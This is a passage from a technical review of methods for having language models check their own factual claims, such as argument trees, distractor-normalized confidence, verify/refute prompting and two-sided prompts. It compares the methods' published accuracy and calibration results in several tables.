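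Asking directly also worked better in a test with a current model. Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, used DeepSeek-V4-Flash to predict the outcomes of debates, such as which side an audience favoured or whether a petitioner won in the US Supreme Court. Across six datasets, the model was right 74.4% of the time when asked directly, 65.7% as an ArgLLM with one level of arguments, and 64.6% with two levels. Han and colleagues raised accuracy to 78.4% by having the model write arguments from each speaker's perspective and taking the claim's base score from a separate decision model. The decision model alone was right 77.0% of the time, so the arguments again added little to a good starting score. Predicting who wins a debate also differs from judging whether a statement is true, because the side that is right can lose.

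### What it means to contest a verdict

Freedman and colleagues want an ArgLLM's verdicts to be contestable as well as accurate. A verdict is contestable if a person can change an argument or a score and the claim's strength will change in a predictable direction. In one of their examples, Mixtral wrongly judged a claim false because it gave a fallacious attacking argument a score of 0.9. Lowering that score to 0.5 changed the verdict to "true".

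DF-QuAD has two proven guarantees. First, raising the score of an argument for the claim never lowers the claim's strength, and raising the score of an argument against it never increases that strength. Second, the same holds for adding a new argument for or against the claim. An attack on an attacker counts as an argument for the claim, because an even number of attacks separates it from the claim.

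The guarantees allow some changes to have no effect. For instance, if one supporter has a score of 1, the total support is already 1, so changing the other supporters does nothing. Quadratic energy satisfies a stricter version of the guarantees, in which the claim's strength always changes.

*ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) describes a public web tool for this. A user enters a claim, such as "Ukraine will join the EU before 2030", and sees the tree of arguments with their scores. The user can then change a score, add an argument or upload documents, and the tool recalculates the result. This is easier than arguing with a chatbot, whose response to an objection is hard to predict.

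Letting users contest a verdict makes it more likely to be true only if the user knows something the model doesn't. A mistaken user can overturn a correct verdict just as easily. Because the correction comes from outside the model, contestability combines self-checking with human review and doesn't show how well self-checking works alone.

Freedman and colleagues also describe the tree as a faithful explanation, because the verdict is calculated from the arguments and their scores. This is true of the last step, but the scores come from a language model without any explanation. In the more accurate version, the score that matters most is the model's confidence in the claim.

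### Ways to score the arguments

Since everything depends on the scores, Zhou, Dejl and colleagues (2025) compared four ways to produce them in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models*. The simplest was to ask the model for a percentage, as before. The other three had the model generate ten responses for each argument and measured how much they agreed:

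- Semantic entropy, which Chakrabarti also used, measures how much the responses differ in meaning.
- Eccentricity uses an NLI model to measure how similar the responses are, then calculates how far they lie from their common centre.
- LUQ (long-text uncertainty quantification) averages how strongly the responses entail rather than contradict one another, also according to an NLI model.

The tests used the same 1,500 claims with Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o mini, one or two levels of arguments, and both kinds of base score for the claim, which made 36 comparisons. Asking for a percentage gave the highest accuracy in 25 of them and was never significantly worse than the best method. LUQ was best in ten, including one tie, and the other two methods were best in one each. Asking for a percentage beat the next best method by up to 14.6 points and never trailed the best method by more than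 2.8.

The gap was widest when the claim started at 0.5, because the arguments' scores alone then decided the result. With GPT-4o mini on TruthfulClaim and one level of arguments, asking for a percentage gave 74.8%, LUQ gave 61.0%, and eccentricity gave 51.2%, which is close to guessing.

This seems to conflict with Matta and colleagues' finding that agreement among sampled answers worked better than a direct question. The results probably differ because one method scores answers and the other scores arguments. A factual question usually has one right answer, so disagreement among the samples suggests that the model is guessing. A true claim can have many good arguments, and a model that writes a different one each time is not necessarily unsure of any of them. A model may also produce the same weak argument every time because no other is available.

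Zhou and colleagues add that agreement is harder to measure in longer texts. They also had to convert the raw results of the three sampling methods into scores between 0 and 1, and spreading the scores evenly over that range may have put these methods at a disadvantage. They ran each test only once and did not test the True/False score that BTProp uses.

Even with the best scores, a claim's final strength wasn't always a good estimate of the probability that the claim was true. Zhou and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the strength and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false). Lower is better, and always answering 0.5 gets 0.25. With Llama 3.1 on StrategyClaim, replacing the neutral starting point with the model's confidence in the claim raised accuracy from 59.4% to 60.0% but worsened the Brier score from 0.239 to 0.324. The model was evidently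 too confident in its wrong answers. GPT-4o mini had a much better Brier score on TruthfulClaim, 0.135.

### The "N/A" fault

Zhou and colleagues also found a mistake in the original prompt for writing arguments. The prompt instructs the model to give an argument only if there is a convincing one, and explains in brackets that this means a non-zero probability that the claim is true. That condition makes sense for a supporting argument, but for an attacking argument it should be the probability that the claim is false. A model that gave a claim no chance of being true could therefore answer "N/A" when asked to attack it, even though a strong attack was needed.

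The claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia could start with a score of 0.5. A model might support it with a weak argument about Sydney's size, scored at 0.2, and attack it with the fact that Canberra is the capital, scored at 0.9. DF-QuAD would then lower the claim's score to 0.15. If the model answered "N/A" instead of giving the attack, and the program counted that as no argument, the claim's score would rise to 0.6 and the verdict would be "true".

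Zhou and colleagues corrected the prompt's wording for attacking arguments. They used the same claims as the earlier study and two of the same models, so comparing the published results shows roughly how much the fault mattered. With the claim starting at 0.5 and one level of arguments, the average accuracy of Gemma 2 and GPT-4o mini over the three datasets was 65.3% with the old prompt and 66.1% with the new one. With two levels, it fell from 67.3% to 66.7%. The models seem mostly to have followed the old prompt as it was intended, as they probably did with the similar slip in BTProp's contradicting prompt. The fault therefore doesn't explain why the arguments did so badly by themselves.

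A more ambitious fix is to train the model to write arguments and score them. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (Freedman, Dejl et al., 2026) does this using claims with known labels. Because DF-QuAD is a simple formula, training can trace an error in the claim's final strength back to the scores that caused it. A separate part of the training encourages the model to give paraphrases the same score. The method also labels a claim "uncertain" when its strength is near the middle, which is a better response to a tie than "true" or "false". It outperformed untrained argument methods on two datasets and was competitive with direct prediction. However, it needs labelled claims, which a user who relies on self-checking may not have.

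### Arguments from several models

Another way to get better arguments is to use more than one model. In *MArgE*, Ng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3-mini) each write up to three arguments about a claim, without assigning them a side. The method merges the arguments into one tree, a stronger model (GPT-4o mini) scores them, and DF-QuAD calculates the result. The table gives accuracy in per cent for trees with one level of arguments.

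| Method | TruthfulClaim | StrategyClaim | MedClaim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single small model | 71.0 | 65.2 | 60.2 |
| Majority vote of the small models | 72.4 | 64.2 | 57.0 |
| MArgE, claim starts at 0.5 | 71.5 | 69.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-4o mini alone | 80.2 | 79.4 | 76.0 |
| Vote of three ArgLLMs, GPT-4o mini also scores the claim | 82.3 | 78.2 | 68.2 |
| MArgE, GPT-4o mini also scores the claim | 83.7 | 79.7 | 71.5 |

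Merging the models' arguments worked better than building a separate tree for each model and taking a vote. But most of MArgE's accuracy came from GPT-4o mini's own assessment of the claim, which added about 13 points on average. Compared with GPT-4o mini alone, adding the arguments raised accuracy by 3.5 points for misconceptions, made almost no difference on StrategyClaim, and lowered accuracy by 4.5 points for medicine, where the small models had much less knowledge than GPT-4o mini. A second level of arguments reduced that loss to 2.7 points but roughly tripled the length of GPT-4o mini's input.

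Ng and colleagues also tried merging arguments with similar meanings, which should reduce double counting, but this lowered accuracy by 0.8 points on average. Perhaps few of the arguments were true duplicates, or perhaps a reason is more likely to be good when two models both give it.

MArgE was compared with debates in which one model defended the correct answer, another opposed it, and GPT-4o mini judged. On TruthfulClaim, with Phi speaking first, the judge was right 84.2% of the time when Llama defended the correct answer against Phi and 59.4% when they swapped sides, so the debaters' skill mattered a great deal. With arguments from the same two models, MArgE reached 81.8%, and nobody had to assign a model to defend the correct answer.

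Stan and Napoletano (2026) go further in *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* and ignore the content of the arguments altogether. Three models (Gemma 3 27B, Phi-4 and GPT-4.1 nano) propose answers to a question, then challenge one another or concede over two more rounds. The method records only which model endorsed or rejected which answer, and gives more weight to models that were more reliable on about 25 questions with known answers. In the simplest case, a model that is right with probability $\mu$ has the weight

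$$w = \log \frac{\mu}{1 - \mu}$$

A model that is right half the time gets zero weight, and one that is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so its support for an answer counts against that answer.

On the same three datasets, the weighted method was right 75.1% of the time, a majority vote 73.4%, and an ArgLLM 78.8%. The ArgLLM ran on a stronger model, GPT-4.1 mini, so its higher accuracy may have little to do with its use of arguments. Its strengths were poorly calibrated, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 16.5 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for the weighted method. This is unsurprising, because a strength of 0.6 in DF-QuAD describes the margin between two sides, not a 60% chance that the claim is true. After Stan and Napoletano corrected the scores with isotonic regression on labelled examples, the ArgLLM had the best Brier score.

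Across 4,500 trials on these true-or-false claims, the discussion itself changed the number of correct final decisions by only 17.

### Does a second model supply independent reasons?

When all three models agreed, they were still wrong 18% of the time. Stan and Napoletano put the models' reliabilities at about 74%, 68% and 68%. If their errors were independent, a unanimous verdict on a true-or-false claim would be wrong only about 7% of the time:

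$$\frac{0.26 \times 0.32 \times 0.32}{0.26 \times 0.32 \times 0.32 + 0.74 \times 0.68 \times 0.68} \approx 0.07$$

The models could see one another's answers, so some of the extra errors may come from models adopting a mistaken majority's answer. But models that have never interacted also make similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. By the formula that Shao and colleagues cite for correlated reports, three such models are equivalent to only 1.18 independent ones. That figure may be too low for factual claims, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction, even if the forecasters share no sources.

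Questions with fixed answers avoid that problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. Models agreed more often when they came from the same developer, shared an underlying architecture, or were individually more accurate. A second model from another company is therefore a better choice than one from the same company, but the two models' errors may become more alike as both improve. Tan and colleagues' finding that Llama shared fewer than a tenth of Qwen's persistent errors is more encouraging, though those models are older and weaker than today's best.

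These studies compare answers and forecasts, and their results may not hold for arguments. Two models might give the same wrong verdict but support it with different false arguments, which would give a scorer more chances to detect the error. They might also reach a correct verdict from the same few textbook facts, and then the second model's arguments would add little. If the second model only writes arguments, the first can still accept every one that fits its own misconception. The second model can reject those arguments if it does the scoring and doesn't share the misconception.

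Choosing a very different model to gain independence can reduce accuracy, since the models most unlike a strong one are often weaker. On MedClaim, GPT-4o mini was more accurate alone than when it also considered arguments from three small models, even though it scored every argument itself.

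## Can comparing rival answers correct a model's overconfidence?

A user with only one model can still check its confidence by asking it about rival answers, which can't be true if the answer being tested is true. Suppose a model gives a score of 0.9 to the claim that a certain footballer was born in 1980, which on its own suggests that the model has learned the date. If it also gives 0.8 to 1985 and 0.8 to 1990, the scores add up to 2.5, but they should add up to no more than 1 because at most one of the dates can be right. The model seems to give any plausible date a high score, so the 0.9 is weak evidence that it has learned the right one. The evidence would be much stronger if the other two dates had scores of 0.03.

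Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, call this tendency suggestibility. In their example, a model that has learned almost nothing about Kang Ji-hwan, a South Korean actor, assigns 60% confidence to the claim that he was born in 1980 and 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. They note that these answers aren't strictly irrational, because a claim can gain some credibility from appearing in a question. But a score that rises because the user mentioned a claim doesn't help the user check it.

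To test for this tendency, they had Qwen3-8B write ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions and score each answer separately. They then added up the scores for each question, adjusting for duplicates. For questions the model got wrong, the totals would be near 0 if its scores reflected its lack of knowledge, or similar to those for questions it got right if its mistakes were firm misconceptions. Instead, the mean and median totals were higher for the questions it got wrong, although some of those totals were near 0.

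Potash found almost no such totals in current models, but his prompts supplied the evidence, so the models had little need to rely on a suggestion.

### Dividing the score among rival claims

Wang and Stengel-Eskin's method, DINCO (distractor-normalized coherence), uses these totals to correct the original score. The model writes alternatives to its claim, called distractors, and scores each one in a separate query. Distractors are rival claims rather than reasons, so "He was born in 1990" conflicts with "He was born in 1980" but gives no grounds for preferring either date. If the original claim is false, one of the distractors may well be true.

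If $s_0$ is the score of the original claim and $s_i$ the score of distractor $i$, the corrected score is

$$\frac{s_0}{\max\left(1,\; s_0 + \sum_i s_i\, u_i\, k_i\right)}$$

The weights $u_i$ and $k_i$ come from an NLI model. $u_i$ is lower when other claims in the set entail the distractor, so two versions of the same date together count about as much as one. $k_i$ is the probability that the distractor and the original claim contradict each other, averaged over both directions.

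In the footballer example, both weights are 1 for each rival date, and the corrected score is 0.9 / 2.5, or 0.36. If the two rivals were "1990" and "the year 1990", each would count half, and the result would be 0.9 / 1.7, or 0.53. Without the NLI weights, the calibration error of the corrected scores for Qwen3-8B on trivia questions rose from 17.1 to 35.8 percentage points. (Calibration error here is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.)

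The "max" in the formula prevents the correction from raising a score. If a claim gets 0.7 and its rivals add only 0.1, the total is below 1 and the score stays at 0.7. This is sensible because the model may have failed to think of the right answer, but it limits this step to correcting overconfidence. The step could not raise the 0.1 score given to the true statement about stars.

BTProp's corrected versions are also rival claims, but its calculation doesn't use the scores the model would give them. With those scores, DINCO's formula would give the original dates for the historian Adiele Afigbo 0.97 / 3.73, or 0.26, if all four sets of dates contradicted one another. BTProp gives them 0.12.

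This works only if the model scores each rival answer separately. If one prompt listed all the dates, the model could use arithmetic to make the probabilities sum to 1, which would hide the conflict without fixing the lack of knowledge that caused it.

The full method averages the corrected score with the share of sampled answers that agree with the original answer. The two parts provide different information. For Qwen3-8B, the most probable of the ten candidate answers also had the highest score on only 592 of the 1,000 questions.

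Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested the method on TriviaQA, on SimpleQA (short factual questions chosen to be hard for leading models) and on claims from generated biographies. Each cell in the table gives the calibration error in percentage points (lower is better), then AUROC in per cent.

| Dataset | Model | Direct question | Agreement among samples | Corrected score | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
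| TriviaQA | Qwen3-8B | 24.0 / 81.7 | 23.6 / 78.5 | 17.1 / 85.3 | 9.7 / 87.9 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen3-1.7B | 38.7 / 72.0 | 23.3 / 78.0 | 8.4 / 80.6 | 17.7 / 83.5 |
| TriviaQA | Llama-3.2-3B | 18.9 / 82.6 | 6.5 / 80.8 | 16.8 / 84.5 | 4.4 / 86.4 |
| TriviaQA | Gemma-3-4B | 30.0 / 70.2 | 30.3 / 71.3 | 21.8 / 79.1 | 12.1 / 81.7 |
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1 | 54.7 / 64.4 | 22.0 / 75.0 | 16.4 / 72.9 | 8.9 / 78.6 |
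| SimpleQA | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.9 / 61.7 | 17.0 / 74.8 | 10.5 / 66.2 | 8.8 / 76.2 |
| Biographies | Qwen3-8B | 43.3 / 62.5 | 16.2 / 77.1 | 19.1 / 68.1 | 7.6 / 76.7 |
| Biographies | Gemma-3-4B | 52.7 / 68.3 | 19.7 / 78.7 | 12.3 / 72.6 | 17.2 / 79.3 |

The corrected score beat the direct question on both measures in every row. It raised AUROC by 1.9 to 8.9 points, so the rivals did more than lower all the scores by the same amount. This benefit is much clearer than that of BTProp's premises alone. But on SimpleQA and the biographies, the corrected score separated true from false less well than agreement among samples did, and much of the full method's AUROC there probably comes from agreement. Taking more samples did not make agreement match the full method. With Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, agreement among 100 samples did worse than the full method with five samples and five distractors.

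The results were weaker when the user could see only the model's text. In that setting, GPT-4.1 had to write its confidence as a number and list the rival answers itself. The full method's AUROC on SimpleQA fell from 78.6% to 60.5%, well below the 75.0% for agreement among samples, although the full method was still better calibrated.

The method also fails when a model scores a false answer far above its rivals. If a model gives 0.95 to Sydney as the capital of Australia, 0.10 to Canberra and 0.05 to Melbourne, the corrected score for Sydney is still 0.86. Some statements, unlike a claim about a birth year, also have no natural set of rivals. For example, "Eating carrots improves night vision" has its own denial but little else to compare it with.

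*Truth in Contrast* (Srey, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) compares the same claim under two prompts instead of comparing rival claims. It measures the probability a model assigns to the claim's wording after a prompt describing factual statements, and again after one describing non-factual statements. The confidence is the first probability divided by the sum of the two, after an adjustment for length. Anything that affects both probabilities equally, such as a rare word, cancels out, much as suggestibility cancels out in DINCO if it affects all the rivals equally.

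Across eight languages, this score had an average calibration error of 11.5 percentage points, compared with 20.6 for the rescaled True/False score. The two had nearly the same AUROC (68.9% and 69.4%). The new score's average Brier score was 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 from always answering 0.5, so it wasn't very informative despite its better calibration.

### Justifying every candidate answer

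An earlier method did ask the model for reasons. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) argued in *Think Twice Before Trusting* that models overrate their own answers because they never properly evaluate the others. In their method, the model first justifies each candidate answer in a separate query, as if that answer were correct. It then receives all the justifications in one prompt and gives its best guesses with a probability for each. The model weighs the justifications itself, whereas ArgLLMs use a formula to weigh the two sides.

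Li and colleagues found that the order of the justifications affected the result, so they ran the second step in both the original and reverse order and averaged the two results. Without this precaution, AUROC on film reviews fell from 87.9% to 75.9%. A question with five options needs seven queries in all.

They tested GPT-3.5 on 300 examples from each of six datasets. The first two datasets in the table involve judging whether a review is positive or negative, the next two involve judging whether one sentence follows from another, and the last two test common sense. The first column of results is for the final prompt without justifications. The second is for the prompt with the justifications replaced by the same number of explanations that the model wrote while answering the question freely. The figures are AUROC in per cent.

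| Dataset | No justifications | Free explanations | A justification for every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 82.8 | 72.4 | 87.9 |
| Flipkart | 79.3 | 76.6 | 81.3 |
| SNLI | 63.6 | 67.1 | 77.9 |
| HANS | 53.3 | 53.7 | 69.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 69.4 | 78.7 | 83.5 |
| PIQA | 76.8 | 81.3 | 83.4 |

Having the model justify every answer worked best on all six datasets. Free explanations, which presumably tended to favour the answer the model already preferred, made the scores worse than no explanations at all on both sets of reviews. When the model justified every answer, calibration error also fell on five of the six datasets (from 24.2 to 4.5 points on IMDB), but it rose from 8.9 to 15.7 on SNLI.

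Averaging over several prompts may explain some of the improvement. A rival method used no justifications and averaged over five prompts with different wording and answer orders. It nearly matched Think Twice on IMDB (87.7%) and beat it on HANS (71.9%) and PIQA (87.9%).

The result most relevant to fact-checking, on TruthfulQA, is also the weakest. The benchmark's open-ended questions invite common misconceptions, and GPT-3.5 and GLM-4 each supplied one candidate answer. Justifying both answers raised the AUROC only from 61.8% to 62.3%. In the review and inference tasks, by contrast, the prompt contained the text being judged, so the model could base its justifications on it.

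The method also depends on the model arguing for answers it wouldn't have chosen. Gemini 1.0 Pro often ignored the assigned answer and justified its own instead. On the Flipkart reviews, it did slightly worse with the justifications (82.0%) than without them (84.0%). These models are all obsolete, and newer ones probably follow such instructions more reliably.

### Asking whether the model can verify and refute a claim

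Another way to compare "true" with "false" is to treat them as separate questions. *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (Allen, Chhikara and colleagues, 2025) describes a bilateral evaluation, which uses one prompt to test whether the model can verify a claim and another to test whether it can refute it. The method repeats each prompt and takes the majority answer. Together, the two answers give four possible outcomes.

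The tests used 400 question-and-answer pairs from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 400 from SimpleQA. Half the answers in each set were correct. The last two columns give the share of each outcome for the three larger models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick.

| Can verify | Can refute | Result | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | true | 21.1% | 22.8% |
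| no | yes | false | 37.8% | 35.7% |
| yes | yes | no verdict: contradictory | 30.1% | 31.0% |
| no | no | no verdict: insufficient knowledge | 11.0% | 10.6% |

The models claimed they could both verify and refute nearly a third of the answers. This looks like suggestibility again, since the models often agreed to whichever task the prompt set. A user who asked only one of the two questions would have missed the conflict.

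A "neither" result can also reveal that a claim is vague. One model declined to verify the claim that America was discovered in 1492 because people had reached the continent earlier, and declined to refute it because it is accurate from the viewpoint of European exploration. BTProp has no "neither" outcome for its vague statement about the adoption of Linux.

Allen and colleagues compared this method with a single question about whether the answer was true. They measured both by macro-F1, counting only the cases in which the method produced a verdict. The smaller models were GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 4 Scout.

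| Dataset | Models | Macro-F1, single question | Macro-F1, two questions | Share given a verdict, two questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | larger | 63.3 | 69.9 | 58.9% |
| GPQA | smaller | 55.9 | 60.8 | 50.4% |
| SimpleQA | larger | 65.7 | 73.6 | 58.4% |
| SimpleQA | smaller | 57.0 | 62.4 | 49.9% |

The gain of five to eight points could come entirely from identifying cases where the model was guessing, without correcting any verdicts. The single-question method was scored on every case, including the difficult ones that the two questions left undecided. If the larger models' single verdicts on GPQA also scored 69.9 on the cases that the two questions decided, and macro-F1 behaves roughly like accuracy, they would have scored about 54 on the rest, which is close to guessing. Identifying those cases is useful, but a fairer test would also let the single-question method skip the 41% of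 cases where the model was least confident.

The extra question also roughly doubles the number of tokens used. In Allen and colleagues' measurements, two questions took 2.6 to 3 times as long as one, although they describe the time as roughly doubling too. For the larger models on GPQA, the average rose from 12.4 to 36.7 seconds per claim.

In an extended version of the same paper, Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026) used the method inside a program that reasons about drug safety. The program started with 228 statements, inferred another 712 and found 92 contradictions, including one caused by an inference that opioids are not addictive. In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so even one would make the program's conclusions worthless. The program uses a logic that keeps each contradiction from affecting unrelated conclusions, so a user can find and examine it. This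 resembles BTProp's use of conflicting scores, but the program must start from a body of statements rather than a single claim.

### A two-sided prompt on recent models

*Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports the most recent test of a two-sided prompt. Ten proprietary models judged whether a source text supported a claim, using 300 examples from each of nine tasks. With the direct prompt, the model gave a verdict of "true" or "false" and a confidence from 0 to 100. With the two-sided prompt, it first filled in "True because" and "False because", then drew a conclusion from both arguments before giving its verdict and confidence, all in one response.

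Hsiao's full recipe combined the two-sided prompt with a warning that began "You have been consistently overconfident in past evaluations". The recipe reduced calibration error for all ten models compared with the direct prompt, but when Hsiao tested each part separately, the warning accounted for almost all of the improvement. In the table, accuracy is balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on supported and unsupported claims) in per cent, and calibration error is in percentage points. The first five models are Hsiao's older group, and the last five are the newer group.

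| Model | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, two-sided | Error, direct | Error, two-sided | Error, warning only | Error, two-sided and warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3 | 79.4 | 8.0 | 10.9 | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| o1 | 80.6 | 80.5 | 11.0 | 10.5 | 7.4 | 5.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.7 | 80.8 | 11.2 | 11.0 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 81.3 | 81.6 | 8.4 | 8.2 | 4.8 | 5.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.7 | 79.5 | 17.7 | 15.7 | 12.9 | 13.5 |
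| GPT-5.2 | 82.4 | 82.6 | 9.7 | 10.6 | 5.8 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.3 | 81.3 | 12.7 | 11.6 | 7.1 | 9.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.9 | 82.0 | 9.1 | 7.9 | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.5 | 82.0 | 10.2 | 10.2 | 7.5 | 8.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.3 | 83.0 | 13.1 | 15.3 | 11.9 | 11.2 |

Arguing both sides without the warning left average calibration error almost unchanged for both older and newer models. It reduced the error slightly for some models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and increased it for others, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The warning alone reduced the error by an average of 4.5 points for the older models and 3.6 for the newer ones. For GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, adding the two arguments to the warning made calibration significantly worse than the warning alone.

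The effect on accuracy depended on the age of the model. Arguing both sides lowered the older group's accuracy by 0.8 points on average. The newer group gained 0.3 points, which was not statistically significant. With the warning as well, the newer group gained 0.7 points over the direct prompt, or about 19 of the 2,700 claims, and the older group lost 1.8. Newer models may be better at writing a case for the wrong answer without being persuaded by it. (Hsiao calls the older models "pre-2025", though three of the five came out in 2025.)

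Hsiao also compared the two-sided prompt with ordinary reasoning before the verdict, using the warning in both cases. Calibration was about the same with either prompt. Accuracy was also nearly the same for the newer models, but for the older ones it was 1.4 points lower with the two-sided prompt. So Think Twice's large advantage over free explanations with GPT-3.5 did not reappear, although the tasks and prompts were different.

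The two-sided prompt spread the confidence scores more widely, especially for the older models, while ordinary reasoning narrowed the spread that the warning had produced. A wider spread gives a user more cut-offs to choose from, but random scores would also be widely spread. Hsiao's measures don't include AUROC, so it's unclear whether arguing both sides made the scores better at separating supported claims from unsupported ones.

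Besides telling the model that it is overconfident, the warning tells it to "actively look for reasons you might be wrong". Koriat and colleagues found that people became better calibrated when they gave a reason against their own choice, and this instruction may have had a similar effect even when the prompt didn't ask the model to write its reasons down. Testing the warning without that instruction would show whether contrary reasons matter or whether telling a model that it is overconfident is enough. If telling it is enough, the warning works much like a temperature adjustment and provides no information about the particular claim.

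These results apply only partly to self-checking, because every claim came with a source text. The models were prompted to quote that text in their arguments, which limited how much evidence they could invent for the wrong side. A model working from memory has no such limit, so arguing both sides could do more harm. It could also help more if writing the second argument brought out a fact the model would not otherwise have used.

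Hsiao's survey of commercial models also shows that word probabilities, which BTProp and the stronger version of DINCO both need, are becoming harder to get. Anthropic has never provided them for Claude, and Google stopped providing them with Gemini 3.0 Pro. OpenAI provides them for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 only in some configurations, and for at most five candidate words instead of the earlier 20. Users of these models may have to rely on stated confidence instead, which would require a new emission table in BTProp. Lacking word probabilities may matter less with newer models. Hsiao found that when models rated summaries, scores based on word probabilities held up better on subjective tasks for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but stated confidence held up better for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.
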